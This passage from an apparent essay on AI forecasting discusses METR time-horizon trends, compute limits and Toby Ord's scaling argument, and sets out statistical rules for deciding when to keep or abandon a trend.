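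The 2033 date now looks too late, because AI systems have since moved much closer to the milestone of a one-month horizon at 50% reliability. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, which is 3.8 doublings short of a month's work. Even at the old pace of seven months per doubling, AI systems would reach the milestone in spring 2028, about when compute growth is due to slow. At four months per doubling, they would reach it in mid-2027. A slowdown from 2028 would therefore hardly delay this milestone, though it could considerably delay longer or more reliable horizons.

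The acceleration is also a problem for the model. METR is confident that Anthropic's recent speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training compute, so the horizon can't be tied to compute by a fixed constant. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's own contribution to research, which Whitfill and colleagues exclude by assumption. They say their model holds only while compute, rather than human or AI labour, limits research. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They also tested the flattening in their data, which lengthened the delays, from two years to seven for a one-week horizon.

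The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown earlier and for a different reason. He argues that every way of using more compute is inefficient because steady gains require exponentially growing inputs. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* (February 2026), he predicted a small slowdown that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

Ord bases his timing mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Companies had been expanding this stage of training from a small base, so the compute it used could grow much faster than their total compute. Ord thought it could grow about tenfold before matching the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and that companies had enough compute for another tenfold increase after that. Beyond that point, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only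 as fast as the companies' total compute.

A hundredfold expansion is a real limit, but when companies reach it depends on how fast they scale. They would take two years if they scaled tenfold a year, and one year if they scaled tenfold every six months. Ord also says that new ways of scaling could appear, as reinforcement learning did. The evidence so far doesn't show the small slowdown he expected for 2026. The capabilities index rose at about its earlier pace, and METR found an acceleration at Anthropic. This weakens his forecast only slightly, because his main prediction is about 2027 and later.

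His argument also suggests that the slowdown might not show up on a chart. Companies can raise a model's scores by letting it think for longer on each problem, which costs more. METR's horizons take little account of cost, so they could keep rising while each gain became far more expensive. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* doubts that the expense always matters. A $100,000 query would be worth its price if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't, even though it would be a poor way to serve ordinary users.

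Some direct evidence also points against a bottleneck before 2028. OpenAI's plans in Whitfill and colleagues' data show no slowdown until about then, and Ord himself expected a large batch of new compute. OpenAI argues that better models bring in revenue that pays for the next round of compute, and Anthropic's revenue in 2026 grew far more than the usual rule for software companies implied. All of this depends on investors and customers continuing to pay, and the planned compute may not be delivered. Still, anyone who forecasts that a compute shortage will cause a slowdown in 2027 has to explain which part of these plans will fail.

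### Keeping the trend, and giving it up

One noisy reading is rarely a reason to drop a trend, as the first example showed. If a reading is too far off for even a break in the trend to explain, a faulty test is a more likely cause than a sudden change in the world. A change in how something is measured, such as the US Census Bureau's broader question about AI, also isn't a reason to drop the trend until someone has applied the old and new versions to the same cases.

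Forecasters should also leave next year's forecast unchanged when someone predicts a slowdown without giving a cause. The claim that "every exponential ends" doesn't help them tell whether a trend has 20 days left or 20 years. The sigmoid that researchers fitted to METR's data in early 2026 had this weakness, because its ceiling came from the curve-fitting and not from any known limit.

Repeated misses in the same direction are a reason to doubt the old trend. If a forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, five misses in a row on the same side happen by chance one time in 16, and eight in a row one time in 128. The International Energy Agency's solar projections had such a run of misses. These odds only apply if the forecasts cover separate periods, because a single surprise can make five forecasts of the same year all miss in the same direction.

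Agreement between independent series can settle sooner whether a trend has broken. Suppose each of two measures multiplies the odds of a break by five. If the probability of a break starts at 10%, one measure raises it to 36% and both together raise it to 74%. If the second measure reuses the first one's data, the probability stays at 36%. Time horizons and the capabilities index both show faster growth since 2024. They use different methods but test many of the same models, mostly on programming and mathematics, so together they are stronger evidence than one series but weaker than two independent ones.

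Forecasters can justifiably depart from a trend before measurements fall below it if a limit on inputs will bind within the forecast period. If OpenAI's compute plans are typical, a forecast for 2027 can assume the present pace as far as compute is concerned, but a forecast for 2031 shouldn't.

### Mixing models and fixing triggers

In cases between these, a forecaster can combine the two models instead of choosing one. After the second reading in the first example, there was a 58% chance that the doubling time had gone from four months to eight. Suppose the horizon is now 10 hours. In a year, it will be 80 hours if the old trend holds and 28 if it has broken. Averaging the two forecasts on a logarithmic scale, weighted by their probabilities, gives 44 hours. As readings arrive, the forecaster updates the weights with the same formula as the odds, so the forecast shifts gradually.

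The 44 hours is a compromise between the two branches, 28 and 80 hours, and the actual value will probably be near one of them. A reader who has to plan for both needs to see both values with their weights. The weights are only as good as the list of models. If growth has sped up and no model on the list allows for it, the old trend will gain weight because it is the least wrong of the models listed.

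Some decisions can't shift gradually. For those, the forecaster can set a trigger before the data arrive, such as at least two of the next three readings falling more than one standard deviation below the trend line. With independent errors, this happens 7% of the time if the trend is intact and 91% of the time if growth has slowed as in the first example. A matching trigger for readings above the line would catch an acceleration but would double the false alarms.

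The forecaster should write down the trigger, the series, the scale, and the trend line with its error. The forecaster should also note that if the test suite changes before the third reading, the count stops until someone has run the earlier models on the new suite and redrawn the line.
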